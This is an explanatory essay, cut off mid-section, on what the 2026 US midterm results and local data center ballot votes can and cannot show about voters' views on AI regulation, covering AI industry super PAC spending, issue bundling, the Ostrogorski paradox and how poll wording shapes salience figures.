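# What elections can and cannot reveal about voter preferences on a niche technology issue

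## The question and the 2026 American elections

An election decides who will hold an office, but people also read it as evidence of what voters want. After almost any election, a party, a company or a campaign group announces that voters endorsed or rejected some policy. A mandate claim is a claim that an election result authorises or demands a particular policy. Such claims are hardest to check on a niche issue, one on which many people have an opinion but few let it decide their vote. American policy on artificial intelligence is a good test case, partly because people disagree about whether it is still a niche issue. On the morning of the November 2026 vote, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described a niche policy debate that was turning into a wedge issue, one that campaigns use to split the other side's supporters.

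On 3 November Americans elected a new Congress. In 41 local contests across ten states they also voted directly on data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Betz (2026) covered those votes for Fox Business in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. A week later Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* panel that AI came last, at 1%, among the things Cygnal's respondents said drove their vote. Yet the respondents also put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers as industries that Democrats should crack down on, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But in NBC's exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor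 in their vote, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*.

The campaign groups were more certain. Public First, which favours stricter rules, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", while its rival Leading the Future said that 2028 would show who actually cares.

### Four questions in one claim

Someone who says that voters rejected AI may mean that voters dislike it, that they care a lot about it, that somebody lost a seat because of it, or that Congress should act. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

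A preference is what a voter would choose on one policy question if a pollster asked about it alone. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data center construction. The poll measured preference because respondents could answer without giving up a party or a favourite candidate.

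Salience is how much weight an issue carries in a voter's choice, as distinct from which side the voter takes. Two Ohioans who both want the ban would give a pollster the same answer, even if one would leave a lifelong party over it and the other would forget about it in the voting booth. Only the first is an electoral threat to a senator who supports data centers. Cygnal and NBC both tried to measure salience, but they asked very different questions and got 1% and 56%, respectively.

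Whether the issue changed who won depends on what the result would have been without the issue, the position or the spending. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that across the country voter anger over data centers "helped fuel" Democratic victories. That could mean that the anger added some votes, or that it added enough to turn defeats into wins. It decided who sits in the Senate only if the second, stronger claim is true. Testing that claim in Ohio would require knowing how Brown would have done against Husted in the same year if nobody had brought up data centers. That result can't be observed, and other factors influenced the same votes. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64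 million on the race to keep Brown out, as White (2026) noted in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and Elon Musk's super PAC supported Husted.

Legislators act on what they believe voters meant, and they can pass laws based on a mistaken belief. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said on the *Newsweek* panel that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, had both grown more sceptical of data centers as Election Day approached. Mamo took both shifts as signs of public resistance, but had not seen either governor's private polling. If Mamo is right, both governors acted on an estimate of public opinion before any votes were counted. After the election, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026,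 *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Mamo was more cautious and did not want to treat local opposition as a national mandate, since some parts of the country are looking for the economic development that data centers might bring.

### How the elections work

Americans vote for a president every four years and for all 435 members of the House of Representatives every two. Senators serve six-year terms, so about a third of the 100 Senate seats are up for election each time. The elections halfway through a presidential term are called midterms. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote of President Donald Trump's second term, and he was not on the ballot.

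Reaching Congress usually takes two elections. In a primary, a party's voters choose its candidate, who then faces the other parties' candidates in the general election in November. Many districts lean so far to one party that the primary is the only real contest. One example is the Manhattan seat that drew the most AI money in 2026, where the Democratic primary would probably determine who went to Congress, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR. This affects how to interpret the results, because a primary reflects the choices of one party's voters rather than those of all voters, as in a general election.

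Much of the advertising in both comes from super PACs ("PAC" stands for political action committee), campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of such spending to *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision. The ban on coordination relies on a signed statement. For example, Digital Freedom Fund's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) covers nearly $3 million of mail about Ohio's Senate candidates, and the signer certified under penalty of perjury that the group, a pro-crypto super PAC, had not consulted a candidate or acted at a candidate's request. Super PACs must name their donors, but "dark money" groups, many of them nonprofits, spend on elections without doing so.

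The United States has no national referendum, but many states, counties and towns put questions directly to their voters through ballot measures. The 2026 measures on data centers were all local. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of the measures, covers outright bans, caps on the electricity a site may use, referendums on the zoning of particular sites, agreements with developers, and non-binding advisory questions that let officials learn what voters think. The Ohio town of Granville, for example, voted for a complete ban, while nearby Sunbury banned only centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A "yes" vote restricted data centers on some ballots and allowed them on others, so Redbud classifies the outcomes as "restrict" or "allow" before counting them.

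### The two networks and their backers

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI spending in the congressional races. One of them, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their firm has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (known as preemption). Its stated mission is to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China pull ahead in AI, as well as "those who support that agenda", which in an election means candidates.

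Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future, and it wants stronger safeguards. Its main corporate backer is Anthropic, an OpenAI rival founded by former OpenAI employees. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, and Gage puts the company's total at $40 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had stipulated that its money could not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million.

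Both sides would accept a federal law on AI, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what the states may do until it exists. Anthropic described Public First Action as a group that opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". Leading the Future's side ran an advertisement warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", referring to rules such as New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. A voter with no strong view of AI might well find both positions reasonable, which is a reason to doubt claims that the public has chosen between them.

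Each network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, and tailors its advertising to each party. Leading the Future has Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans; Public First has Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found Think Big praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another AI-funded advertisement promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Curi observed that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely left AI out. Voters could easily have seen them without knowing that groups in a dispute over AI had paid for them.

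Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, did run advertisements attacking candidates over their records on AI. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI industry employees and on unions of teachers and professors, and Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group. Gage classes both as populists, whose complaint is about who controls the technology. Meta and Google funded super PACs in state races.

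AI companies and their executives are parties to this dispute. They would be subject to the rules in question, they compete for customers and investors, and they or their backers financed a large share of the campaigning on both sides. One of the leading AI companies was the main corporate backer of the network that wants tighter rules, so the dispute does not simply set the industry against the public interest. Anthropic's claims about what voters want deserve as much skepticism as those of OpenAI's president. Some of the sources have interests too. Cygnal is a Republican firm, and NPR disclosed under its story on AI money that Anthropic supports it financially.

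### How much they spent

The most commonly cited figure for AI super PAC spending is $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. It comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the researcher and industry critic Molly White. A second tracker, from the publication *Transformer*, put the total at $72.3 million on 6 November. By Gage's breakdown, groups that want more AI regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), gives $250 million for the crypto and AI industries together and $170 million for crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This is consistent with the $79 million figure but does not independently confirm it, because both come from White's own work.

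Trackers differ over which groups count as AI groups and which reports they include. In the South Carolina Senate race alone, published figures for AI money behind the Republican, Darline Graham, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. The groups' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on 3 December, after both trackers had published their totals, so the final total may still change. It is best given as between $70 million and $80 million.

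Campaign Legal Center's figure is much larger. It counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and dark money groups by late September. This total measures contributions rather than spending on congressional races. Leading the Future, for example, finished with more than $20 million in the bank.

The AI groups' $79 million is a lot of money for one area of policy but rather little for an American election. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which adds up federal filings through 13 November, shows $3.2 billion of outside spending in the general elections for Congress and $777 million in the primaries. The AI groups' share of that total is about 2%. Musk alone contributed more than $400 million. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, spent about $471 million, according to Greenwood's *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (2026).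 More than $170 million of that was spent in the last three weeks, over twice what all the AI groups spent in the whole cycle.

The AI money was more prominent in the primaries. According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, which would be 6% to 7% of all outside spending at that stage. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, in the Manhattan primary. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

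### Who won

Democrats took both chambers of Congress. According to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026), they captured seven Republican Senate seats to reach at least 54 of the 100, and an Associated Press estimate gave them about 255 of the 435 House seats. They gained more than 40 seats in the House. The new Congress sits from January 2027. Most legislation in the Senate needs 60 votes in practice, so a law on AI will require Republican support, as well as either a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

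## How opinions on many issues become one vote

A voter who cared about AI in November 2026 also had views on prices, health care, immigration and the president, but had only one vote in each race to express them all. Voting for a candidate means voting for the candidate's positions on every issue, a problem known as issue bundling. *Issue-bundling*, a paper built around a survey experiment, gives the example of a secular, well-paid American who supports gay rights and also wants lower taxes. In a two-party system, that person has to give up one or the other, and the vote count does not show which.

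### A model of one vote

Suppose that candidate D is running against candidate R. A simple model gives each voter a score:

score = party attachment + (weight × difference on issue 1) + (weight × difference on issue 2) + …

The voter backs D if the score is above zero and R if it is below. Party attachment is positive for someone inclined to vote for D's party regardless of the issues, and negative for someone inclined to vote for R's. The weight is the issue's salience for this voter. The difference ranges from −1 to +1. It is +1 if D holds the voter's position and R holds the opposite one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if the voter finds the two candidates equally good on the issue.

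Take a voter who leans Republican and would like AI regulated, but not very much. D supports regulation and R opposes it. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| | Weight | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party attachment | | | −3 |
| Economy | 5 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Health care | 4 | +0.5 | +2 |
| AI regulation | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | −2.5 |

This voter backs R, the candidate who opposes AI regulation. Without the AI issue, the total would have been −3 and the voter would still have chosen R. Counting every vote for R as a vote against regulation would misinterpret this one.

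If the party attachment is −0.3 instead of −3, everything apart from AI adds up to −0.3, because the economy and health care still cancel out. The AI term of 0.5 lifts the total to +0.2, so this voter backs D because of AI. An AI term of that size can change the vote only if everything else adds up to between −0.5 and 0. More generally, an issue changes a vote only if its term (weight times difference) has the opposite sign from the sum of the other terms and is larger in size.

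An issue can decide a person's vote only if the candidates differ on it, the voter knows they differ, and the voter's other considerations are nearly balanced. The more the voter cares about the issue, the less balanced those other considerations need to be. But someone who cares a great deal about AI and believes, even mistakenly, that both candidates want the same law will not choose between them on that issue. Voters' need to know how the candidates differed was a real obstacle in 2026, because the two big AI networks' advertisements mostly didn't mention AI.

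The model leaves out turnout. Someone who would always choose D over R might usually stay home but vote this time because of a data center down the road, which adds a vote for D without changing anyone's mind. The weights are also hard to observe, as the gap between Cygnal's 1% and NBC's 56% suggests.

### Winning the election and losing on every issue

Even if every voter chooses purely on policy and weighs all issues equally, the winning party can hold the minority position on every issue. A small example has five voters, three issues and two parties, X and Y. Each cell in the table shows which party the voter agrees with on that issue, and each voter votes for the party they agree with on more issues.

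| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

X wins the election 3–2, but a 3–2 majority sides with Y on every issue: voters 1, 4 and 5 on issue 1, voters 2, 4 and 5 on issue 2, and voters 3, 4 and 5 on issue 3.

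Nine of the 15 opinions in the table favour Y, but X wins more voters because of how those opinions are spread. A party needs to match only two of a voter's three opinions to win that voter. X matches exactly two for each of voters 1, 2 and 3. Y matches all three for voters 4 and 5, one more than it needs, and only one for each of the others, which is too few to win them.

This is a strict form of the Ostrogorski paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) traces the paradox to a 1902 treatise in which Ostrogorski attacked party-based representation and argued for procedures closer to direct democracy. Rae and Daudt named the paradox in 1976.

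Suppose issue 1 is AI regulation, which Y supports. Three of the five voters want regulation, but one of them votes for X, and X wins. X's donors then wrongly announce that voters have rejected regulation.

The paradox in the table cannot occur if the majorities on the issues average at least 75%, a result known as the rule of three-fourths. For the majority's package to lose, more than half of the voters must each disagree with more than half of it. More than a quarter of all the opinions in the table must then be minority opinions, so the majorities must average less than 75%. In the example they average 60%. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends the rule to voters who give issues different weights. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) describes a second condition that rules out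 the paradox, which is that no two voters differ on more than about 41% of the issues. The example doesn't meet this condition either, because voters 1 and 2 differ on two of the three issues.

The 71% of Ohioans who wanted a temporary ban on new data centers come close to three-quarters, but that doesn't help much, because the rule applies to the average majority across all the issues the parties disagree about. The problem gets worse when voters differ in how much weight they give each issue. If they all use the same weights, Baharav and colleagues show, there is always a package that opponents cannot outvote and that matches majority opinion on issues carrying more than half of the total weight. If voters use even two different sets of weights, such a package may not exist, and the packages that can survive a vote may be very far from what majorities want on each issue.

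None of this shows how often real elections go wrong in this way. In *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, Drutman attributes to bundling the fact that national elections were extremely close even though polls show majorities siding with Democrats on health care, abortion, guns and climate. Matsusaka compared policy with majority opinion on ten high-profile issues across all 50 states and found that they matched 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bundling may not be the whole explanation, since courts, lobbying and slow legislatures could also produce mismatches. Whatever the cause, a 59% match rate makes representatives' actions a poor basis for inferring what the public wants.

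### A committed 5% against an indifferent 70%

The Ostrogorski voters cared equally about everything. Real voters don't, and this hurts majorities on niche issues in particular.

In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 voters, scores based on every issue except AI are spread evenly from −10 to +10. The 500 voters with positive scores prefer D, and the 500 with negative scores prefer R. D then supports AI regulation and R opposes it. Seventy percent of the voters favour regulation but give it a weight of only 0.1, so it changes the votes only of those with scores between −0.1 and 0. That is 1/200 of the full range, so D gains three or four votes from these 700 voters. Another 5% oppose regulation and give it a weight of 10. Half of these 50 voters had preferred D, and all 25 switch to R. The remaining 25% of the electorate doesn't care about regulation. On balance, D loses more than 20 votes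 by taking the side that 70% of voters prefer.

With scores spread this evenly, a group's influence depends on its size times the weight it gives the issue, which is 70 × 0.1 = 7 for the majority and 5 × 10 = 50 for the minority. The majority would match the minority if its weight rose to about 0.7, still only a fourteenth of the minority's. The minority's advantage is therefore large but easily lost, and an issue can become unsafe for politicians to ignore even if most people never care about it very much.

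In *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, Besley and Coate (2008) give three reasons why competition between parties for votes may fail to deliver what most people want on a particular issue. All three depend on each voter having a single vote for a whole bundle of issues. In their model, two parties differ over public spending, and a majority of citizens also wants some regulation.

Policy on regulation can go against the majority for three reasons. First, party members choose the candidates. If most voters decide on spending, members can pick someone who shares their own minority view on regulation without hurting the party's chances. Second, committed voters can make the majority's position lose votes. Suppose Party A adopts the regulation. It loses its own supporters who strongly oppose the regulation, but it doesn't gain Party B's supporters who want it, because they care more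 about spending. Party B faces the same calculation, so both parties run candidates who oppose the regulation. Third, an interest group's campaign money pushes candidates in the same direction. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* proves that the chance that policy follows the majority falls to zero in the cases with committed voters or an interest group.

Besley and Coate's remedy is the citizens' initiative, which lets people put a law directly on the ballot. This separates the issue from others, as the local votes on data centers did in 2026. The remedy is imperfect. In Grandi's example, three voters decide on three proposals, and each supports a different two. All three proposals pass 2–1, though nobody voted for all of them. If there is money for only two, the voters have together approved a combination that none of them thought possible.

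### What governors and senators do

If committed minorities matter, politicians should cater to them only when seeking votes. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, tested this on American governors. Many states bar governors from running again after a fixed number of terms, usually two, so a state's governor can sometimes seek reelection and sometimes can't. List and Sturm compared state spending on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources in these two situations, using data from 48 states from 1970 to 2000. This spending came to less than 2% of state budgets, and most voters probably never thought about it.

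One study classed the eight states with the highest share of residents in three large environmental organisations as "green" and the rest as "brown". Where elections were competitive, governors who could not run again cut environmental spending by about 20% in green states and raised it by about 9% in brown states. In both cases, governors seem to have dropped a policy they had kept up to win votes. Governors who had won their last election with roughly 65% to 70% of the vote showed no such change, presumably because they had never needed the extra support.

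Environmental groups were small, with membership ranging from 0.25% of the population in Mississippi to just over 2% in Vermont. Campaign donations do not explain the pattern well. In 1998 environmental groups gave $26,856 in total to the races for governor in the eight green states, while oil and gas companies gave about $1.1 million. But the green-state result depends on a few states, such as Vermont and Oregon. When List and Sturm counted ten states as green instead of eight, the drop in spending there was no longer statistically significant. They consider this natural because the added states have smaller environmental groups. Consistent with the result, *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016) found that power plants spent less on cleaning up water pollution in states with a Democratic governor who could not run again.

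In *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to US Senate votes on guns, the environment and abortion. In 2017, fewer than 3% of Americans named any one of these issues as the country's most important problem. Guns are the best-known case. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, polls found 90% support for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate voted the measure down the following April.

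Senators' terms are staggered, so when a bill comes to a vote, some senators are close to an election and others have years to go. Bouton and colleagues compared these groups, and also compared each senator's votes early and late in a term. Democrats in the last two years of their terms were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights than other Democrats. Tom Harkin of Iowa cast 11 votes on gun bills and sided with gun owners once, in 2008, the only time such a vote fell shortly before his re-election. Republicans shifted towards environmental protection as elections approached, but by only about 2 points. Retiring senators and those with very safe seats did not shift.

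Senators did not switch positions on abortion. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* attributes this to committed minorities of similar strength on both sides, which mean that a senator who switches loses about as many single-issue voters as they gain. An issue can therefore decide many people's votes and still have no net effect on the election result or on politicians' positions.

The size of the minority also matters. Democrats changed their votes on guns only in states with a moderate number of subscribers to gun magazines. Senators could ignore gun enthusiasts where they were rare. In states where they were very common, the theory is that senators vote with them all the time, so there is no late change to see, even though these senators may be under the most pressure.

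These studies measure what politicians did, and only indirectly what voters did. They show that governors and senators acted as if small groups would vote based on one issue. Politicians could be overestimating those groups, although those who repeatedly win competitive elections probably have some idea of where their votes come from.

The committed minority on AI is harder to identify. Researchers can estimate gun owners' commitment from magazine subscriptions and environmentalists' from membership lists, but AI regulation has no obvious equivalent. The most likely candidates are people who live near a proposed data center. If they do vote on the issue, then in a state like Ohio they are, unlike the gun lobby, on the same side as the indifferent majority, so a politician would gain few votes by defying them. The theory does not imply that their commitment extends to safety reporting or federal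 preemption of state AI laws.

### Do voters choose on policy at all?

This assumes that policy moves at least some voters. Many political scientists have doubted that, and see party loyalty as similar to loyalty to a sports team, which people acquire early and then use to decide what to believe. If they are right, party attachment in the model would be so large for most people that the issue terms would hardly matter.

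In *Partisan Intoxication or Policy Voting?*, Fowler (2020) reviewed the evidence that people vote out of party loyalty rather than for policies. He found none of it compelling, mainly because loyalty and policy preferences usually predict the same vote. Fowler compares this to buying cola. A person who buys the same brand every week may be devoted to the brand or may just like the taste, and their purchases look the same either way. Likewise, someone who always votes Republican may be a blind loyalist, or may want low taxes and restrictions on abortion and know that Republicans offer them.

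To tell whether people vote out of party habit or on policy, a researcher needs cases where the two would lead to different votes. One is the American South, where white voters who had been Democrats for generations moved to the Republicans after the national parties switched positions on civil rights. Voters acting on party habit should have stayed Democrats. Fowler also ran survey experiments that randomly varied the characteristics of hypothetical candidates, and concluded that the weight of the evidence favoured policy voting.

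Critics answered that party loyalty also works indirectly, by shaping which policies people like. If a Republican opposes AI regulation because Republican leaders do, then a vote based on that opinion is indirectly a vote based on party. Critics also re-examined the South and the hypothetical candidates. After accounting for party leaders' decisions and the amount of information competing for voters' attention, they found that voters responded less to policy than Fowler had found. Other evidence suggests that the effect of policy views depends on the voter. In *Partisan Bias, Political Information and Spatial Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, Jessee (2010) found that policy views had virtually no effect on candidate choice among partisans who knew little about politics.

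Fowler's case against the strong version of party loyalty is persuasive, and the southern example is hard to explain away. But it is weak evidence that a niche issue affects votes. Policy as a whole could move votes even if a given policy moves almost none, since voters could put nearly all the weight on the economy, abortion and immigration. Experiments with made-up candidates also give respondents information that real voters often lack. Respondents meet the model's second requirement just by reading that candidate A would regulate AI and candidate B would not, while a voter in 2026 who saw an AI-funded advertisement about MAGA had not met it.

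The dispute matters more in the long run. If party attachment depends partly on what a voter has thought of the party's policies over the years, a party that held an unpopular position on AI for a decade would slowly lose some of that attachment, but it would not if attachment is mostly habit. A single election cannot show which explanation is right.

### An issue that few voters rank highly

On either view of party loyalty, a minor issue can sway only voters whose other reasons for choosing a candidate are almost evenly balanced. The Niskanen Center's *Do moderate voters matter?* discusses research by Fowler suggesting that many of these voters are moderates, whose opinions fall between those of the two parties' leaders, and that moderates vote a little less often than others but are the swing voters who matter. A district that one party wins by 30 points has few voters who can be swayed,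 so that party's candidate could hold almost any view on AI and still win. The victory would show only that the view did not lose the candidate the election.

A niche issue can decide a close race, but it may not be the only issue that does. In the example with 1,000 voters, the indifferent 70% gave D three or four extra votes, which widened the margin by about 0.7 percentage points. If D won by half a point, AI regulation decided the election. So did every other issue worth half a point or more to D, and there may have been a dozen of them. Supporters of each issue could truthfully say that D would have lost without it, but that could not give all of them a mandate.

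Ohio's Senate race met more of the requirements than most, because Sherrod Brown spent months telling voters how the candidates differed on data centers. If Jon Husted had also turned against data centers, the difference would have shrunk towards zero and the issue would have stopped affecting the vote, even though public opinion would have swayed both candidates. An issue can therefore have its greatest effect on policy in races where it has no effect on the result. That may be roughly what was happening with Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, if they grew more sceptical of data centers because they feared the voters.

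## What voters say mattered to their vote

Pollsters can't observe how much weight a voter gives an issue, so they ask. A voter's own report of how much an issue affected their vote is called the issue's stated importance. In 2026 polls on AI and data centers, the results ranged from 1% to 57%. Lundry (2026) gathered several of these results in *Data Center Doldrums* a few days after the election. The table adds two more and paraphrases the questions.

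| Survey | Question | Respondents | Paid for by | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were in the vote for Congress | Voters, from a pool of about 80,000 | Seven news organisations | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor AI data centers were | The same pool | The same seven | About one in four crucial |
| NBC October poll | Most important issue facing the country | Voters, October | NBC News | 3% AI data centers |
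| TrueDot | Most important issue in the respondent's vote | 1,952 registered voters, 29 October | OpenAI | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | A random half of the 1,952 | OpenAI | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all, and only then how much | The other half | OpenAI | 33% influenced |
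| Cygnal | What drove the vote | Respondents after the election | Not stated | 1% AI, last on the list |

The TrueDot rows show that most of the disagreement between polls comes from the questions they asked. In that single survey, the share of respondents who cared about data centers was 3% or 57%, depending on the question. That 54-point gap is almost as large as the 55-point gap between NBC's 56% and Cygnal's 1%. Differences in sample, timing or sponsor may also have contributed, but not much.

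Surveys with similar questions produced similar results, regardless of who paid for them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in hearing that voters don't care about data centers, but its poll's 57% was close to the news organisations' 56%, and its 3% matched the figure in NBC's October poll. Cygnal's figure deserves the least weight because Mills reported it without the exact wording or sample size.

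All the figures except Cygnal's are about data centers, or about AI and data centers together. None of these surveys asked how much AI regulation mattered.

### One poll under several names

The two "crucial" figures, NBC's 23% and AP's one in four, come from the same survey, so their close agreement doesn't corroborate either one. The research firm SSRS (2026) lists ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, MS Now, NBC and the Associated Press as partners in a single project, the Voter Poll, which replaced the networks' exit poll and AP's VoteCast survey. The Voter Poll covered its first general election for Congress in 2026.

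The partners share the questions as well as the interviews. In its methods statement for the previous year's poll, SSRS (2025) explained that the networks write the questionnaire together and that each may put its own name on the results. CBS News (2025) published findings from that shared survey as "CBS News exit polls". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this finding comes from the same answers as NBC's 56% and so does not confirm it. Lundry's article counts NBC, AP and CBS as three Election Day surveys, and anyone who averages polls that way will count this one three times.

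The AP Voter Poll is useful, though it is only one survey. Calling it an "exit poll" is slightly misleading, because most respondents never met an interviewer outside a polling place. According to WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), an explanation by two AP journalists, SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters by phone and online from 22 October, then about 25,000 more in person in 15 states on Election Day. It drew the first group from a random sample of registered voters and from two survey panels, one of which recruits some members through internet advertising and other non-random methods. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) gives the size as about 80,000. Counts in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) show that SSRS put some questions to only half the respondents, which would still be nearly 40,000 people. In a simple random sample of that size,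 chance alone would rarely shift a result by more than half a percentage point, but a larger sample would not clarify what respondents meant by "major factor".

### "What is the most important issue?"

Asking voters to name the one issue that mattered most to their vote keeps them from calling every issue important out of politeness. A respondent who names the economy can't also name data centers. But the answers show only each voter's top issue, so an issue that came second for every voter in the country would score zero.

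An issue doesn't have to come first to decide a vote. One of the invented voters in the previous section cared ten times as much about the economy as about AI regulation, yet backed the Democrat because of AI. If TrueDot had asked that voter for the most important issue, the truthful answer would have been "the economy". An issue can also come first without changing a vote, as when a lifelong Democrat cares most about data centers but would have voted for the Democrat anyway. So the share of votes that the issue changed could be higher or lower than 3%.

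The score also depends on the other options listed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that voters' main worry about data centers was the price of electricity, and that the cost of living came top in NBC's October poll. Someone angry about a power bill could choose either answer. Reason took this as evidence that the 3% understated the anger about data centers. That is plausible, but it weakens any claim about AI, because these voters would be just as angry if an aluminium smelter had raised their bills.

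In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005), Christopher Wlezien argued that the standard American question about the "most important problem" facing the country mixes how much people care about a subject with how badly they think it is going. People mention the economy less in a boom, for example, though they presumably still care about having a job. Wlezien found that much of the change in answers over time came from changes in how bad things were. Replacing "problem" with "issue" may not help much, since *Distinguishing Between "Most Important Problems" and Issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien 2011) found that British respondents answered the two wordings in very similar ways.

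The issues voters mention can overstate or understate how much they care about AI policy. Reason was right that 3% is far more than data centers would have received in 2024, but some of that rise could reflect more construction and higher bills rather than greater concern about technology policy. And if AI seems to be going reasonably well, people who would punish a politician for deregulating it may not mention it.

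### The "moral values" election of 2004

An exit-poll question of this kind once produced a national story about what an election meant, and political scientists then spent years checking it. In 2004 the exit poll asked voters which one issue mattered most in deciding their vote for president, and offered seven answers:

| Issue | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Moral values | 22% |
| Economy and jobs | 20% |
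| Terrorism | 19% |
| Iraq | 15% |
| Health care | 8% |
| Taxes | 5% |
| Education | 4% |

Four in five of the "moral values" voters had backed the Republican president, George W. Bush. On the same day, eleven states passed bans on same-sex marriage. Commentators concluded from these facts that religious conservatives had re-elected Bush because of gay marriage and abortion.

The table doesn't support that, because terrorism and Iraq were separate answers that together drew 34%. If the pollsters had offered "national security" as one answer and split "moral values" into abortion, gay marriage and the candidates' honesty, the headlines would have been about the war. Gary Langer, then director of polling at ABC News, objected in the *New York Times* within days that "moral values" was a catch-all in a list of policy issues.

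In *Voters Liked Campaign 2004, But Too Much "Mud-Slinging"*, the Pew Research Center (2004) tested how offering a list affected voters' answers. Pew gave some voters a list much like the exit poll's, and 27% picked moral values. It asked others to name the most important factor in their vote in their own words, and only 14% mentioned morals or values. Fewer than half of the voters who picked moral values from the list explained it in terms of issues such as abortion and gay marriage, and some meant the candidates' character.

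In *Moral Issues and Voter Decision Making in the 2004 Presidential Election*, Hillygus and Shields (2005) used a post-election survey to estimate how well opinions on different issues predicted the vote, rather than relying on what voters called important. After accounting for party and other opinions, they found that gay marriage and abortion added little to the prediction, while the war, the economy and terrorism added much more. They found no effect of the two moral issues among independents, in closely fought states, or even in states voting on marriage bans.

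In *The Religion Card* (2008), Campbell and Monson found that the marriage measures did bring out white evangelicals for Bush, while discouraging some secular voters from turning out. So the measures probably did matter to one part of the electorate. But the 22% figure isn't evidence of this, because voters understood the phrase they chose in several ways, and the list split competing concerns into separate options.

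### "Was it a factor in your vote?"

On the day after the 2026 election, Reason ran the headline "It Was a Data Center Election After All". The line below it told readers that a majority of voters had called data centers a top issue. What the majority had actually done was to call them a crucial or major factor, and they had said that about other things too. By Lundry's account of the NBC figures, 90% of voters said it of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. (Reason's article itself was more careful, and called it silly to credit the Democrats' margins to any single issue.)

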